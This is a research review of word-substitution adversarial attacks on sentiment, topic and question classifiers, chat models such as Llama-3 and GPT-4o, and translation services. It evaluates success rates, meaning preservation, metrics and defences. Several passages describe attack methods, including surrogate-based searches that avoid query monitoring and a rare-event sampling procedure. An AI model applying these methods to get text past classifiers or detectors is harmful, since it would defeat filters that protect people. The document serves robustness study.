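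Perplexity can flag strange wording but does not measure whether the meaning has changed. "Rivals the bottom japanese animations", for example, is a plausible phrase. Perplexity also varies too much among ordinary texts for a single cut-off to work. In Formento and colleagues' examples, the unaltered question "Does Mercury make for good Slip N Slide material?" has a perplexity of 1,224, while an altered version of another question, "Did the Wehrmacht impacting the outcome of the War to Conclude All Wars?", has a perplexity of 112.

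None of these filters addresses a further problem with the Wehrmacht question. The correct answer is "false" because "The War to End All Wars" is a nickname for the First World War, which ended before the Wehrmacht existed. Replacing "End" with its synonym "Conclude" breaks the nickname that the answer depends on, but the altered question still scored 0.89 for similarity.

These problems persist with newer victim models because researchers often reuse the older attacks. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), which tests language models as reviewers of scientific papers, shows that BERT-Attack changed "implicit relation discovery" to "explicit relation discovery". TextFooler changed "the model" to "the paragon" in the same sentence.

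### What happens when the limits are tightened

Morris and colleagues asked people to judge the output of two attacks said to preserve meaning. TextFooler was used against BERT, and an earlier attack based on a genetic algorithm was used against an older type of network. For each combination of attack and dataset, they chose 100 successful examples at random and collected ten judgments of each from paid online workers. The workers saw both versions of each text and rated their agreement that the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").

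TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70, both below the 4 that Morris and colleagues required. In some earlier studies, raters judged only whether the original and changed texts were similar. Morris and colleagues think this makes the attacks seem more successful than they are, because two sentences that share most of their words look similar even when their meanings differ.

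Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to choose new limits. People agreed that a word swap preserved meaning when the cosine similarity of the word vectors was at least 0.9, and that a whole passage kept its meaning when its sentence similarity was at least 0.98. TextFooler had accepted word similarities of 0.5. Morris and colleagues used a different sentence encoder from Formento and colleagues, so the two groups' sentence thresholds are not on the same scale. They added LanguageTool as a grammar filter and ran TextFooler's search again on BERT.

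| Dataset | Meaning rating, original limits | Meaning rating, tighter limits | ASR, original limits | ASR, tighter limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (long film reviews) | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR (short film reviews) | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI (pairs of sentences) | not rated | not rated | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI (pairs of sentences) | not rated | not rated | 95.1% | 14.8% |

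On the last two datasets, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The word-vector limit accounted for most of the fall in success rates. Removing it raised them to between 53% and 87%, while removing the grammar filter raised them by less than two percentage points. The choice of search method mattered little by comparison. Under the tighter limits, the genetic search succeeded on 12.0% of short film reviews and TextFooler's search on 10.6%.

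Some of the missing 70 to 90 percentage points may have come from fair examples, because a strict filter discards good replacements along with bad ones. Chiang and Lee's results suggest that a limit of 0.9 on word vectors removes many true synonyms. The filter also lets some errors through, since LanguageTool misses most wrong verb forms. The lower rates therefore measure how often this search succeeds within these limits, not how often BERT fails on all fair rewordings.

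Some of the surviving examples do expose a clear fault. One review advised readers to "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd", and BERT correctly labelled it negative. When "film" was replaced with "films", BERT changed the label to positive. The new sentence is grammatical, gives almost the same advice, and is still clearly negative.

### What readers make of altered texts

The most direct check is to show people the altered texts and ask for the label. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, did this with 378 adults and nine word-level attacks on DistilBERT sentiment classifiers. Participants gave the correct label to 88.8% of original reviews and 71.9% of altered ones. The attacks differed widely, and the source of the replacement words seems to matter:

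| Attack | Source of replacements | Altered texts that readers labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| BAE | BERT or a similar model | 55.4% |
| CLARE | BERT or a similar model | 55.4% |
| BERT-Attack | BERT or a similar model | 71.1% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8% |
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted word vectors | 85.9% |

With two possible labels, 55% is close to chance. TextFooler's figure does not differ significantly from the figure for unaltered reviews, even though Morris and colleagues' raters were on average unsure whether TextFooler preserved meaning. Its replacements often damage a sentence but leave the reviewer's opinion of the film unchanged.

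Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that 28% of altered texts changed class for human readers. But readers also disagreed with the dataset on 11% of the original reviews, so the attacks account for only about 17 percentage points. Participants suspected that a computer had altered 60% of the adversarial texts. The study sampled texts evenly across a range of perturbation sizes, so heavily altered texts may be more common in it than in an attack's usual output.

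Automatic meaning scores can be badly wrong, even in recent work. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) replaced or deleted words to attack classifiers from before the chat-model era. On a fact-checking task, they fooled a version of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, every time, with an average meaning score of 0.84 out of 1. Human evaluators examined a sample of the fact-checking examples, 96% of them made against that model, and judged that 7% kept the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. These results are more damaging for fact-checking than they would be for news topics, because a change of meaning can easily make a true claim false. Fazla and colleagues think many of the changed meanings came from letting a BERT-like model propose the replacements, as BERT-Attack does, and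 suspect that deletions produced much of the nonsense.

Guo and colleagues (2026) had ten volunteers label examples made by five attacks, 50 for each combination of attack and dataset. The volunteers gave 63% to 70% of the altered short film reviews their original label, and 64% to 91% of the altered long ones. GPT-4o, which was also used as a judge, labelled 91.5% of the original short reviews correctly, but only 61% to 66% of the altered ones. These figures are close to the volunteers', though a language model is a doubtful judge on its own because it may be misled by the same word changes as the model under attack.

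These checks suggest a rough correction. If v is the share of successful examples that keep their correct label, the share of correctly answered items on which the attack exposed a real fault is

valid ASR = v × ASR.

When LBA attacked BERT on short film reviews with at most 50 calls, its attack success rate was 90.7%, and GPT-4o gave the original label to 66% of the altered texts. Multiplying these gives an estimate of about 60% for attacks that succeeded without changing the review's correct label. The true figure could be higher, because some of GPT-4o's disagreements with the original label are mistakes. Also, when an attack stopped at a text whose correct label had changed, a longer search might have found one that kept it.

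The correction for BERT cannot be applied unchanged to newer models. If a model understood sentiment perfectly, an attack could change its answer only by changing the sentiment, so every recorded success would be unfair. As models improve, attacks should succeed less often, and a larger share of their successes should be unfair. Human checks therefore matter more for recent models, but most published checks cover older ones. Guo and colleagues' volunteers saw only examples made against BERT, and Formento and colleagues report no human ratings for their attacks on chat models.

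In Guo and colleagues' tests on short reviews, LBA changed 20% of the words to fool a variant of GPT-4o and left a similarity of 0.79, compared with 14% and 0.85 for BERT. The other attacks on the GPT-4o variant changed about a third of the words, with similarities of 0.66 to 0.68. The 71.7% success rate against this model therefore probably includes a larger share of unfair examples than the rate for BERT.

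Formento and colleagues' 19.7% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct may be more reliable, because they changed at most five words and, like TextFooler, chose replacements using counter-fitted vectors. But the same method produced the "heed" review, and without human labels nobody can tell how typical that review is.

### Whether odd wording excuses the model

People often understand oddly worded text, such as hurried messages, clumsy machine translations and the writing of language learners. One of TextFooler's altered reviews contains the words "they does a ok operating of painting this family". Most readers would take that as mild approval, and a good classifier should do the same.

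This argument holds whenever people can still tell what the correct label is. It does not apply to an attack that replaces "top" with "bottom", because the model should then change its answer. It is weak for "a blithely serious heed", where people might not agree on any label. Even when the argument holds, a model that fails on odd text such as "they does a ok operating" may still handle the range of normal English that customers write, so a claim about everyday reliability needs examples that read like everyday English.

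For security, the standard depends on what the attacker needs. Morris and colleagues point out that a student trying to get a copied paper past a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar, while people who download an illegal document know that someone has altered it and do not mind. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that most malicious text has to work on human readers as well as on the filter. A fake news story about "Donald Hobo" may get past a detector, but it will not mislead anyone. Their conclusion that existing attacks are impractical where people are involved goes too far, because their participants did not suspect about 40% of the altered texts, and an attacker can read the output and send only the versions that look natural.

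## Word changes in texts to be classified

Formento and colleagues ran four word-level attacks on two small instruction-tuned models from 2024, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Each test used 500 texts from one of three datasets: SST-2 (positive or negative film reviews), AG News (news items on four topics) or StrategyQA (true-or-false questions).

The baseline was unguided rewriting with synonyms. TextHoaxer and SSPAttack searched using only the label, while confidence elicitation used the model's stated confidence and could change at most five words. Two of the printed examples have six changed words, so the program may not have enforced this limit strictly. The last four columns give attack success rates.

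| Model and dataset | Clean accuracy | Unguided synonyms | TextHoaxer | SSPAttack | Confidence elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SST-2 | 90.6% | 2.2% | 8.4% | 9.7% | 19.7% |
| Llama, AG News | 61.6% | 0.3% | 19.4% | 26.7% | 30.7% |
| Llama, StrategyQA | 60.2% | 1.7% | 24.7% | 29.7% | 45.7% |
| Mistral, SST-2 | 87.9% | 3.6% | 16.1% | 14.1% | 17.9% |
| Mistral, AG News | 66.0% | not reported | 26.4% | 20.0% | 38.3% |
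| Mistral, StrategyQA | 59.9% | 1.2% | 26.2% | 31.0% | 39.3% |

On SST-2, the success rate against Llama ranges from 2.2% to 19.7%, depending on the attack. A tester who tried only TextHoaxer would have reported 8.4% and thought Llama about twice as resistant as Mistral, though confidence elicitation succeeds about equally often on both. Each figure is a minimum, because a better search might find wordings that these attacks missed.

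Unguided changes had almost no effect on either model. Sultana and colleagues found the same with larger models when they tested PromptAttack, the method from which Formento and colleagues took their unguided baseline. PromptAttack prompts a language model to make character, word and sentence edits. It succeeded on at most 1.2% of texts with GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B.

The highest success rates are on StrategyQA, where confidence elicitation reduced Llama's accuracy from 60.2% to 32.7%. That is below the 50% expected from guessing, but the attacker gets several tries at each question. If a model guessed at random on each new wording, an attacker with four wordings would get at least one wrong answer 94% of the time. A high success rate on a task that the model can barely do is therefore weak evidence that the word changes caused the errors.

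### More synonyms and more words

Formento and colleagues also varied how much the confidence elicitation attack could do to Llama, using about 100 texts per dataset:

| Synonyms tried per word | Most words changed | SST-2 | AG News | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 8.2% | 10.1% | 12.7% |
| 10 | 5 | 20.0% | 17.4% | 52.3% |
| 50 | 5 | 32.6% | 30.9% | 61.9% |
| 10 | 1 | 11.8% | 9.0% | 23.8% |
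| 10 | 20 | 22.4% | 33.8% | 50.0% |

Trying 50 synonyms instead of one raised the attack's success rate about threefold on AG News, fourfold on SST-2 and almost fivefold on StrategyQA. Some of that gain probably comes from worse replacements. The attack takes its synonyms from a list of nearest neighbours, and Chiang and Lee found that very few of the first 30 neighbours in such lists are true synonyms in context. The 0.84 similarity threshold removes only some of the bad replacements.

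Raising the limit on replaced words from five to 20 helped only on AG News, which has the longest texts. Film reviews and StrategyQA questions have fewer replaceable words.

The figures from samples of 100 texts are rough. On SST-2, the rate was 27.6% with a limit of ten words and 22.4% with a limit of 20, a difference of five reviews, even though an attacker allowed to change 20 words can make any change that one limited to ten can. On AG News, the rate was 17.4% with ten synonyms and five words, but 30.7% in the main test on 500 texts, which appears to have used the same settings because the number of calls per text was nearly equal.

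These tests ran at a temperature close to zero. At 0.7, where the model's answer can vary between calls, confidence elicitation succeeded on 35.8% of the film reviews given to Llama, up from 19.7%, and on 78.4% of the news items given to Mistral, up from 38.3%. Some of those labels may have changed by chance rather than because of the new words, but chance seems unlikely to explain the whole rise, since unguided synonyms succeeded on no more than 4.2% of texts at that temperature.

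The August 2024 version of GPT-4o was harder to fool. With 20 synonyms per word and at most five words changed, confidence elicitation succeeded on 14.6% of film reviews, 9.2% of news items and 29.7% of StrategyQA questions. SSPAttack succeeded on 5.3%, 1.1% and 20.0%. Formento and colleagues then gave their attack 50 synonyms per word, added a ranking of the words by importance, and raised the limit to ten changed words for reviews and 20 for news. Its success rates rose to 28.4%, 14.8% and 36.8%. The successful attacks on news items took an average of 412 calls each, which a commercial provider might notice. Each rate is based on about 100 texts.

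### Labels that lie close together

Wang and colleagues report much higher rates for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025. They used two datasets with more labels. Emotion consists of Twitter messages that express one of six emotions, and SST-5 consists of film reviews in five grades from "very negative" to "very positive". Their attack, TDOA, makes 50 initial calls to train its surrogate, then sends the victim either one altered text or up to five. They compared it with confidence elicitation, which used 12 to 17 calls per text, and LimeAttack, an earlier hard-label attack that used about 26.

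| Attack | GPT-4o, Emotion | GPT-4.1, Emotion | GPT-4o, SST-5 | GPT-4.1, SST-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDOA, one try | 40.8% | 50.3% | 32.0% | 50.8% |
| TDOA, five tries | 63.7% | 75.2% | 56.1% | 80.7% |
| Confidence elicitation | 58.0% | 60.3% | 55.6% | 66.8% |
| LimeAttack | 23.1% | 24.9% | 31.1% | 30.5% |

The results for two other hard-label attacks, HQA and Leap, appear to contain an error. On GPT-4.1, HQA has a success rate of 32.4% on both datasets, and Leap has 29.3% on both. Each attack's similarity score and average number of calls are also identical across the datasets. Two different datasets are very unlikely to produce the same numbers, so someone probably copied a set of results into the wrong rows. These GPT-4.1 figures are therefore unreliable, as is any claim that TDOA beats HQA or Leap on that model.

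Allowing five tries raises TDOA's success rate by 23 to 30 percentage points. On GPT-4o and SST-5, the first altered text succeeds on 32% of the reviews, and at least one of the five succeeds on 56%. If each of the five had an independent 32% chance of success, at least one would succeed on 85%. The later candidates may be weaker than the first, and some reviews may be hard to attack with any of them.

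Both groups used confidence elicitation to attack GPT-4o, so their results allow a rough check on the effect of the label set. The attack succeeded on 14.6% of the SST-2 reviews and 55.6% of the SST-5 reviews. Both datasets come from the same collection of film reviews and differ most obviously in the number of labels. A change from "negative" to "very negative" counts as a success on SST-5 but would leave the answer on SST-2 unchanged. The comparison is not exact, since the two groups may have used different settings and different versions of GPT-4o.

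Close labels also make it harder to keep the correct answer fixed. Replacing "superb" with "good" leaves a review positive, so a model that changes its answer on SST-2 makes an error. On SST-5, the same replacement may turn a "very positive" review into a "positive" one, so the changed answer may be correct. Some of the attacks counted as successes on SST-5 probably changed the correct label in this way. Wang and colleagues also count any changed label as a success, whether or not the first label was correct, so their rates are not attack success rates in the usual sense. Counting only reviews that crossed between the positive and negative grades would come closer to what the SST-2 results measure.

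The older classifiers in the study, trained on SST-5 itself, were about as easy to fool as GPT-4.1. With five tries, TDOA succeeded on 82.7% of reviews against DistilBERT and 76.8% against RoBERTa, compared with 80.7% against GPT-4.1.

TDOA's success rate also depends on how many clusters it sorts the victim's labels into. It targets the most distant cluster, which is farther away with four clusters than with two. Going from two clusters to four raised the average success rate from 38.0% to 50.4% but lowered the average similarity to the original text from 0.976 to 0.947. Wang and colleagues chose three clusters as a compromise.

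### Two defences

Wang and colleagues tested two defences against the one-try version of TDOA. The first, a self-reminder, adds warnings before and after the text that the input may be adversarial. The second uses GPT-4o to paraphrase every text before it reaches the classifier, which may replace an unusual synonym with a more common word.

| Victim and dataset | No defence | Self-reminder | Paraphrase |
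|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Emotion | 40.8% | 34.0% | 21.4% |
| GPT-4.1, Emotion | 50.3% | 45.6% | 36.0% |
| GPT-4o, SST-5 | 32.0% | 28.5% | 26.5% |
| GPT-4.1, SST-5 | 50.8% | 46.6% | 44.3% |

The self-reminder lowered the success rate by only three to seven percentage points. This is unsurprising, since the altered texts contain no suspicious instruction for the model to ignore, and a warning does not identify which word was changed or what the original was.

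Paraphrasing worked better on Emotion, where it nearly halved the rate for GPT-4o, than on SST-5, where it lowered the rate by about six points. This may be because a paraphrase can itself make a review slightly more or less positive, which is enough to change its grade. Wang and colleagues do not report how the defences affected accuracy on unaltered texts, so it is unclear whether the defences prevent more errors than they cause.

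TDOA also did not adapt to the defences, as its choice of words did not take into account that the text would be rewritten. An attacker who could run trial texts through the paraphraser might look for replacements that survive it, which could reduce the protection.

### Prompting a model or training it for the task

Developers can ask a general model for a label (zero-shot classification) or first train it on labelled examples. Liang and colleagues compared both approaches using Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model from 2024. For the trained version, they froze the model's original weights and trained a small set of added weights to output the correct label's number. They attacked 1,000 texts from each dataset with PivotAttack and seven other hard-label methods, allowing 100 calls per text. The last two columns show PivotAttack's reported success rates. The Yahoo dataset has questions on ten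 topics, and the others have texts labelled positive or negative.

| Dataset | Average words | Clean accuracy, zero-shot | Clean accuracy, trained | Success, zero-shot | Success, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 8 | 85.3% | 95.8% | 52.6% | 29.6% |
| MR (film reviews) | 18 | 79.7% | 97.0% | 44.1% | 32.1% |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 79 | 88.5% | 97.1% | 21.8% | 6.5% |
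| Yelp (business reviews) | 133 | 89.0% | 98.3% | 16.1% | 3.9% |
| Yahoo (questions) | 151 | 23.7% | 64.0% | 93.5% | 46.2% |

(The average of eight words is for the whole SST-2 dataset. The attacked sample contained only reviews longer than ten words.)

Training appears to make the model more resistant on every dataset, but part of the difference may come from how Liang and colleagues count successes. They define the attack success rate as the proportion of "successfully misclassified examples", which could include texts that the model already got wrong. Consistent with this reading, all eight attacks have a reported success rate above the model's error rate before the attack, for both versions of Qwen2.5 and on all five datasets. Counting the initial errors as successes would guarantee this pattern, which otherwise need not occur.

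If R is the reported rate and C is the clean accuracy, a count that includes the initial errors leaves 1 − R of the texts correct after the attack. The usual attack success rate would then be

ASR = (C − (1 − R)) / C = (C + R − 1) / C.

For the zero-shot model on MR, this gives (0.797 + 0.441 − 1) / 0.797 = 30%. The trained model's rate is also 30%, so the apparent benefit of training disappears on that dataset. The zero-shot and trained rates become 44% and 27% on SST-2, and 73% and 16% on Yahoo. Under this reading, training would still help on most of the datasets, but the size of the benefit is uncertain unless Liang and colleagues confirm how they counted.

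The 93.5% on Yahoo is weak evidence about word substitution under either reading. The zero-shot model chose the right topic for only 23.7% of the questions, when random guessing would get 10%. Its answers evidently had little to do with the questions, and PivotAttack altered them by changing only 1.1% of the words, or fewer than two per question. Some topics also overlap, so a question about a quarrel with a sister could reasonably belong under "Society & Culture" or "Family & Relationships".

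Zero-shot results were similar for Google's Gemma 3-1B, a small model from 2025. PivotAttack's reported rates were between 34.9% and 62.2% on the two-label datasets and 88.7% on Yahoo, where the clean accuracy was 19.6%. Alibaba and Google each publish base and instruction-tuned versions at these sizes, and Liang and colleagues do not specify which they used. If they prompted the base versions, the zero-shot rates may be too high for instruction-tuned models.

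### Long texts

Among the two-label datasets, the zero-shot Qwen model was much harder to fool on long reviews than on short ones. A long review usually expresses its opinion several times, so replacing one word of praise leaves others in place. The attacker also had the same 100 calls for a Yelp review of 133 words as for an MR review of 18 words, so it could test far fewer replacements per word in the Yelp review.

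Guo and colleagues attacked 500 reviews from each of two datasets, with at most 50 calls for the short reviews in MR and 200 for the longer ones in Yelp. Even with more calls allowed, the chat models they tested were harder to fool on the long reviews. The last column shows how much of each Yelp review their attack, LBA, changed.

| Victim | Success, MR | Success, Yelp | Words changed, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
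| Llama-2-7b-chat | 89.6% | 63.1% | 12.9% |
| Vicuna-7b | 96.6% | 74.7% | 9.8% |
| GPT-4o variant | 71.7% | 50.7% | 22.3% |

BERT does not follow this pattern. With the same budgets, its rate was 90.7% on MR and 97.1% on Yelp. Long texts therefore do not protect every model, at least when the attacker can replace any number of words. The Yelp reviews in this test averaged 152 words, so LBA's final texts differed from the originals in about 15 words for Vicuna and 34 for the GPT-4o variant. In the other hard-label attacks, the final texts differed in 35 to 53 words. Confidence elicitation stopped at about five replacements, and a model that withstands that many may still fail after 34.

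Guo and colleagues give the full name of the victim model in the GPT-4o row as GPT-4o-mini-tts, which is OpenAI's name for a text-to-speech model. They presumably used a different member of the GPT-4o family, but it is unclear which one.

The effect of text length can also be confused with the effects of other dataset features. In Formento and colleagues' tests, AG News has longer texts than SST-2, yet the confidence elicitation attack succeeded more often on AG News with both Llama and Mistral. AG News also has four labels instead of two, and both models were much less accurate on it before the attack. Either difference could outweigh the effect of length.

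### Word changes and typing errors in older models

Early comparisons of word and character attacks used models that cannot follow instructions. Vitorino, Maia and Praça (2024), in *Adversarial Evasion Attack Efficiency against Large Language Models*, tested versions of BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT, ALBERT and XLNet that were already trained to classify film reviews. The misclassification rate in the table is the share of texts that the model labelled wrongly under attack.

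| Attack | Misclassification rate | Words changed per text | Calls per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack (replaces words freely) | 80–100% | 2.4–3.1 | 85–135 |
| ChecklistAttack (replaces words from a fixed list) | 10–40% | 1.1–1.2 | about 2 |
| TypoAttack (adds, deletes or swaps characters) | 50–90% | 1.6–1.8 | 339–381 |

BERT-Attack did the most damage to all five models. Typing errors changed fewer words and may be easier for a reader to overlook, but finding the right ones took about three to four times as many calls. ChecklistAttack had few replacements to try, so it needed few calls but usually failed.

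There is little reason to trust the exact percentages. Every rate is a multiple of ten, which suggests that Vitorino and colleagues may have used as few as ten reviews per test. With ten reviews, an observed rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate between about 19% and 81%. The difference between BERT's 50% and ALBERT's 80% under typing errors could then be due to chance.

Some of BERT-Attack's successful changes also distort the meaning of the text, a problem that other researchers found. In one review, it replaced "opportunity" with "need", "suspense" with "screenplay" and "tremendous" with "most", so that a director who had worked "with tremendous skill" now worked "with most skill". The altered review still gives mild praise, but its meaning is quite different.

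### Results on newer models

Word-level results for models released in 2026 appear scarce. Even papers from 2026 mostly report attacks on older models. Liang and colleagues attacked Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, and two of the three chat models that Guo and colleagues attacked date from 2023. GPT-4.1 is the most recent model attacked in the results above.

Other recent work has tried to make the attacks stronger. *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact* (Enhos, Wein and Alfeld, December 2025) describes an attack on sentiment analysis that builds a dictionary of harmful substitutions from earlier data and reuses them on new texts. It succeeded on 99.7% of texts with an average of 27 calls. That rate may not apply to chat models, but the method could let attacks need fewer calls wherever the same substitutions work on many texts.

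*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) used a genetic algorithm to combine word replacements. In its best result, the attacked model's accuracy fell from 76.8% to 5.8%, an attack success rate of 92%. BAE, an older attack, left the accuracy at 27.6%, a success rate of 64%. But the new attack changed almost twice as many words and set no minimum similarity to the original text. It also needs the attacked model's raw scores.

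Transferred attacks avoid that requirement. *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) searches for replacements on a group of surrogate models, giving the models different weights in each round so that the altered texts do not depend too heavily on any one of them. It then sends the victim only the most promising texts and counts the attack as successful if any of them works. The paper reports higher success rates than earlier transferred attacks in tests on commercial services from Alibaba and Google and on large language models. Because the search runs entirely on the attacker's own models, a provider that watches for long runs of similar queries would have little to detect.

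## Word changes in texts to be translated

A translation, unlike a label, can change without getting worse. It should also change when the meaning of the source does, as when "lineage" replaces "blood". Researchers who attack translation systems therefore need a rule for how bad a translation must become for the attack to count as a success. They have used several rules, and each either counts some correct translations as failures or misses some wrong ones.

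### Lost overlap with the reference

The usual rule looks at how far the BLEU or chrF score falls. Write y for the translation of the original text, y′ for the translation of the altered text and r for the reference translation. Then

relative drop = (BLEU(y, r) − BLEU(y′, r)) / BLEU(y, r).

A fall in score from 40 to 30 is a relative drop of 0.25. Some papers report only the points lost, which makes systems hard to compare, because the same ten-point loss from a score of 20 is a relative drop of 0.5.

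The weakness of this rule is that r translates the original text, not the altered one. BLEU takes the geometric mean of the shares of one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences in the translation that also occur in the reference. Suppose a 20-word translation matches its reference exactly and scores 100. If the attacker replaces one word in the middle of the source and the system translates the new word correctly, the four shares fall to 19/20, 17/19, 15/18 and 13/17, and BLEU falls to 86. With three such words, spaced well apart, BLEU falls to 54, although the system has made no mistake in either case.

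Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation*, give a real example. A Chinese sentence stated that high and new technologies had promoted development in Asia, Europe and America. After three substitutions that were supposed to be synonyms, it credited "the high-level leadership" with promoting growth, and an older translation model rendered those changes correctly. BLEU against the original reference fell from 39.2 to 2.9, a relative drop of 93%. (Both translations left out America, so the attack did not cause that error.)

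The rule can also understate damage. BLEU gives all words equal weight, so dropping "not" may lower the score no more than writing "big" instead of "large". chrF penalizes changed word endings less than BLEU does, but it relies on the same outdated reference.

### Weighing the output against the input

Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, proposed a stricter rule: the translation must lose more meaning than the source did. Let s be the similarity between the original and altered sources, from 0 to 1, and let d be the relative drop in the translation's score, or zero if the score does not fall. The attack succeeds when

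d > 1 − s, which is the same as s + d > 1.

If the altered source keeps a similarity of 0.85 and BLEU falls from 40 to 30, the relative drop in BLEU, d, is 0.25. This exceeds the source's 0.15 loss of similarity, so the attack succeeds. If the similarity is only 0.70, the same fall in BLEU is less than the 0.30 loss of similarity, and the attack fails. Badly damaging the source sentence is therefore not enough for an attack to succeed.

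However, d still depends on the original reference. In the example about technologies and leadership, Zhang and colleagues measured a BLEU of 61.3 between the two Chinese sources, so s = 0.61. With d = 0.93, the sum is 1.54, and the rule counts the attack as a clear success even though the model followed the new source.

The result also depends on the similarity measure. Sentence encoders often give high scores even to sentences whose meaning has been reversed. Suppose an encoder gives 0.95 to a source in which "top" has become "bottom". Translating that word faithfully would lower the BLEU score by 14% in the 20-word example above, and 0.95 + 0.14 is more than 1. A measure based on word overlap would give a lower s and might reverse the result.

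### Translating back into the source language

Zhang and colleagues avoid the reference altogether. They translate each text into the target language and back again, then check how much of it survives. Write f for the system under attack and g for a second system that translates in the other direction. The round trip turns the original x into x̂ = g(f(x)) and the altered text x′ into x̂′ = g(f(x′)). The effect of the attack is

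E(x, x′) = S(x, x̂) − S(x′, x̂′),

where S is the BLEU score between a text and its round-trip copy. If the original scores 60 and the altered text 15, the effect is 45 points, or 75% of the original score. Because this rule compares the altered text with its own copy, a system that translates "leadership" correctly should get "leadership" back and lose nothing.

One of their examples shows an error that comparing the output with a reference cannot reveal. In October 2020, Google Translate turned "John Biden just win the election" into Chinese that said he had just won. When a user changed "win" to "lost", the Chinese stayed the same, so it now said the opposite of the English. Both of the earlier rules would record a failed attack, because the output's overlap with the reference had not fallen.

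The round-trip rule can miss this error too, at least when BLEU measures the similarity. Suppose the Chinese is translated back as "John Biden just won the election". That sentence differs from both the version with "win" and the version with "lost" by one word in the same position, so the two BLEU scores are equal and E is zero. To detect the reversal, the researcher would need a measure of whether two sentences contradict each other.

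The second translator causes further problems. The rule counts its mistakes against the system under attack. If the first system leaves a difficult word untranslated, the second may copy it back, giving a bad translation a perfect score. The rule also does not check that the altered source kept its original meaning. Zhang and colleagues rely on their choice of replacement words to preserve it, but "technologies" was still replaced with "leadership".

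A fourth rule applies a text classifier to the translation. *A Classification-Guided Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation* (2023) counts an attack as successful when the translation moves to a different class, for example from negative to positive. In one example, the translation praises a "surprisingly fun comedy", the opposite of the source's meaning. This rule catches reversals that may barely affect BLEU. It misses a wrong date, name or sum of money, because those rarely change the class of a text. And if the attacker's changes altered the opinion in the source, a correct translation will also change class and be counted as a successful attack.

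### Attacks on translation systems

Most of the evidence concerns systems built only to translate. Zhang and colleagues attacked systems that included the English–German and English–Russian winners of a 2019 competition. They replaced 20% of the words in each sentence with words that have similar BERT vectors, after filtering for grammar. The table shows the average fall in the round-trip score.

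| System | Random replacements | Searched replacements |
|---|---|---|
| English–German (2019) | 43% | 92% |
| English–Russian (2019) | 43% | 92% |
| Chinese–English Transformer | 49% | 96% |

Changes found by search have a much larger effect than random ones, as they did in classification. But the search maximized the same score that the table reports, so it will have found weaknesses in the measure and the second translator as well as in the system under attack. Falls of more than 90% therefore probably overstate how often a reader would be misled.

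Zhang and colleagues also reused some of their examples to test two online translation services, Baidu and Bing. The round-trip score fell from 41.8 to about 18 on Baidu and from 38.2 to about 15 on Bing. Examples from a simpler greedy search were about as damaging as those from the full search, which took around eight minutes per sentence. Zhang and colleagues did not test the services on randomly altered sentences, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from the search rather than from replacing a fifth of the words.

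One of the Bing examples is debatable. The altered source says that patients may cause thousands of deaths, but Bing's translation says that disease and dysentery can cause them. The translation is unfaithful, but it makes more sense than the source, and some human translators would have made the same correction.

Wang and colleagues attacked three online services in 2025 with TDOA, the attack that searches on a surrogate model. The services translated English sentences into French and Chinese, and the attack sent each service either one altered text or up to five. The figures are relative drops in BLEU.

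| Service | French, one try | French, five tries | Chinese, one try | Chinese, five tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| Ali | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Baidu | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.60 |

The paper's abstract describes 0.64 as an improvement over earlier attacks, but 0.64 is TDOA's score. Its largest improvement over the best earlier attack on the same service and language was 0.11. For Chinese, the earlier attack PROTES matched TDOA on Ali and did better on Baidu, with a drop of 0.68.

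However, PROTES did more harm to the source, with altered texts that had a similarity of about 0.67 to the originals, compared with 0.87 for TDOA's. Michel and colleagues' rule takes this into account. On Google's French translations, TDOA with one try gives 0.23 + 0.88 = 1.11, which passes, while PROTES gives 0.20 + 0.69 = 0.89, which fails. TDOA passes on all three services and both languages, at least on average figures.

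Those averages still include faithful translations of altered words. Wang and colleagues give only relative drops, so readers cannot tell how good the translations were before the attacks, and the figures are a poor basis for ranking the services. They are also little evidence about instruction-tuned models, because the attackers sent text to the services without an instruction, and the companies may use any kind of model.

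### Attacks on language models asked to translate

*Cross-Entropy Attacks to Language Models via Rare Event Simulation* (Ni, Gong and Liu, 2025) is closer to this report's topic. It uses one method to attack classifiers, translation systems and two small language models from 2024, Llama-3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Gemma-2 (2 billion).

The method treats a damaging set of word changes as a rare event and gradually makes it more likely. Each word in the sentence gets a list of replacements, all of which must appear both among a language model's suggestions for that position and in a thesaurus. At first, every replacement for a word is equally likely. The attacker then draws 100 altered sentences at random, has the victim translate them, and gives each one the score

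(1 − BLEU × translation similarity) × source similarity.

BLEU and translation similarity both compare the translation with the reference. If BLEU is 0.20, the translation similarity 0.75 and the source similarity 0.80, the score is (1 − 0.20 × 0.75) × 0.80 = 0.68. The attacker keeps the higher-scoring half of the sentences and sets each replacement's probability to the fraction of those sentences that contain it. If "Admiral" appears in 30 of the 50 sentences kept, its probability becomes 0.6. After up to 50 rounds, the attacker uses the most likely choice for every word.

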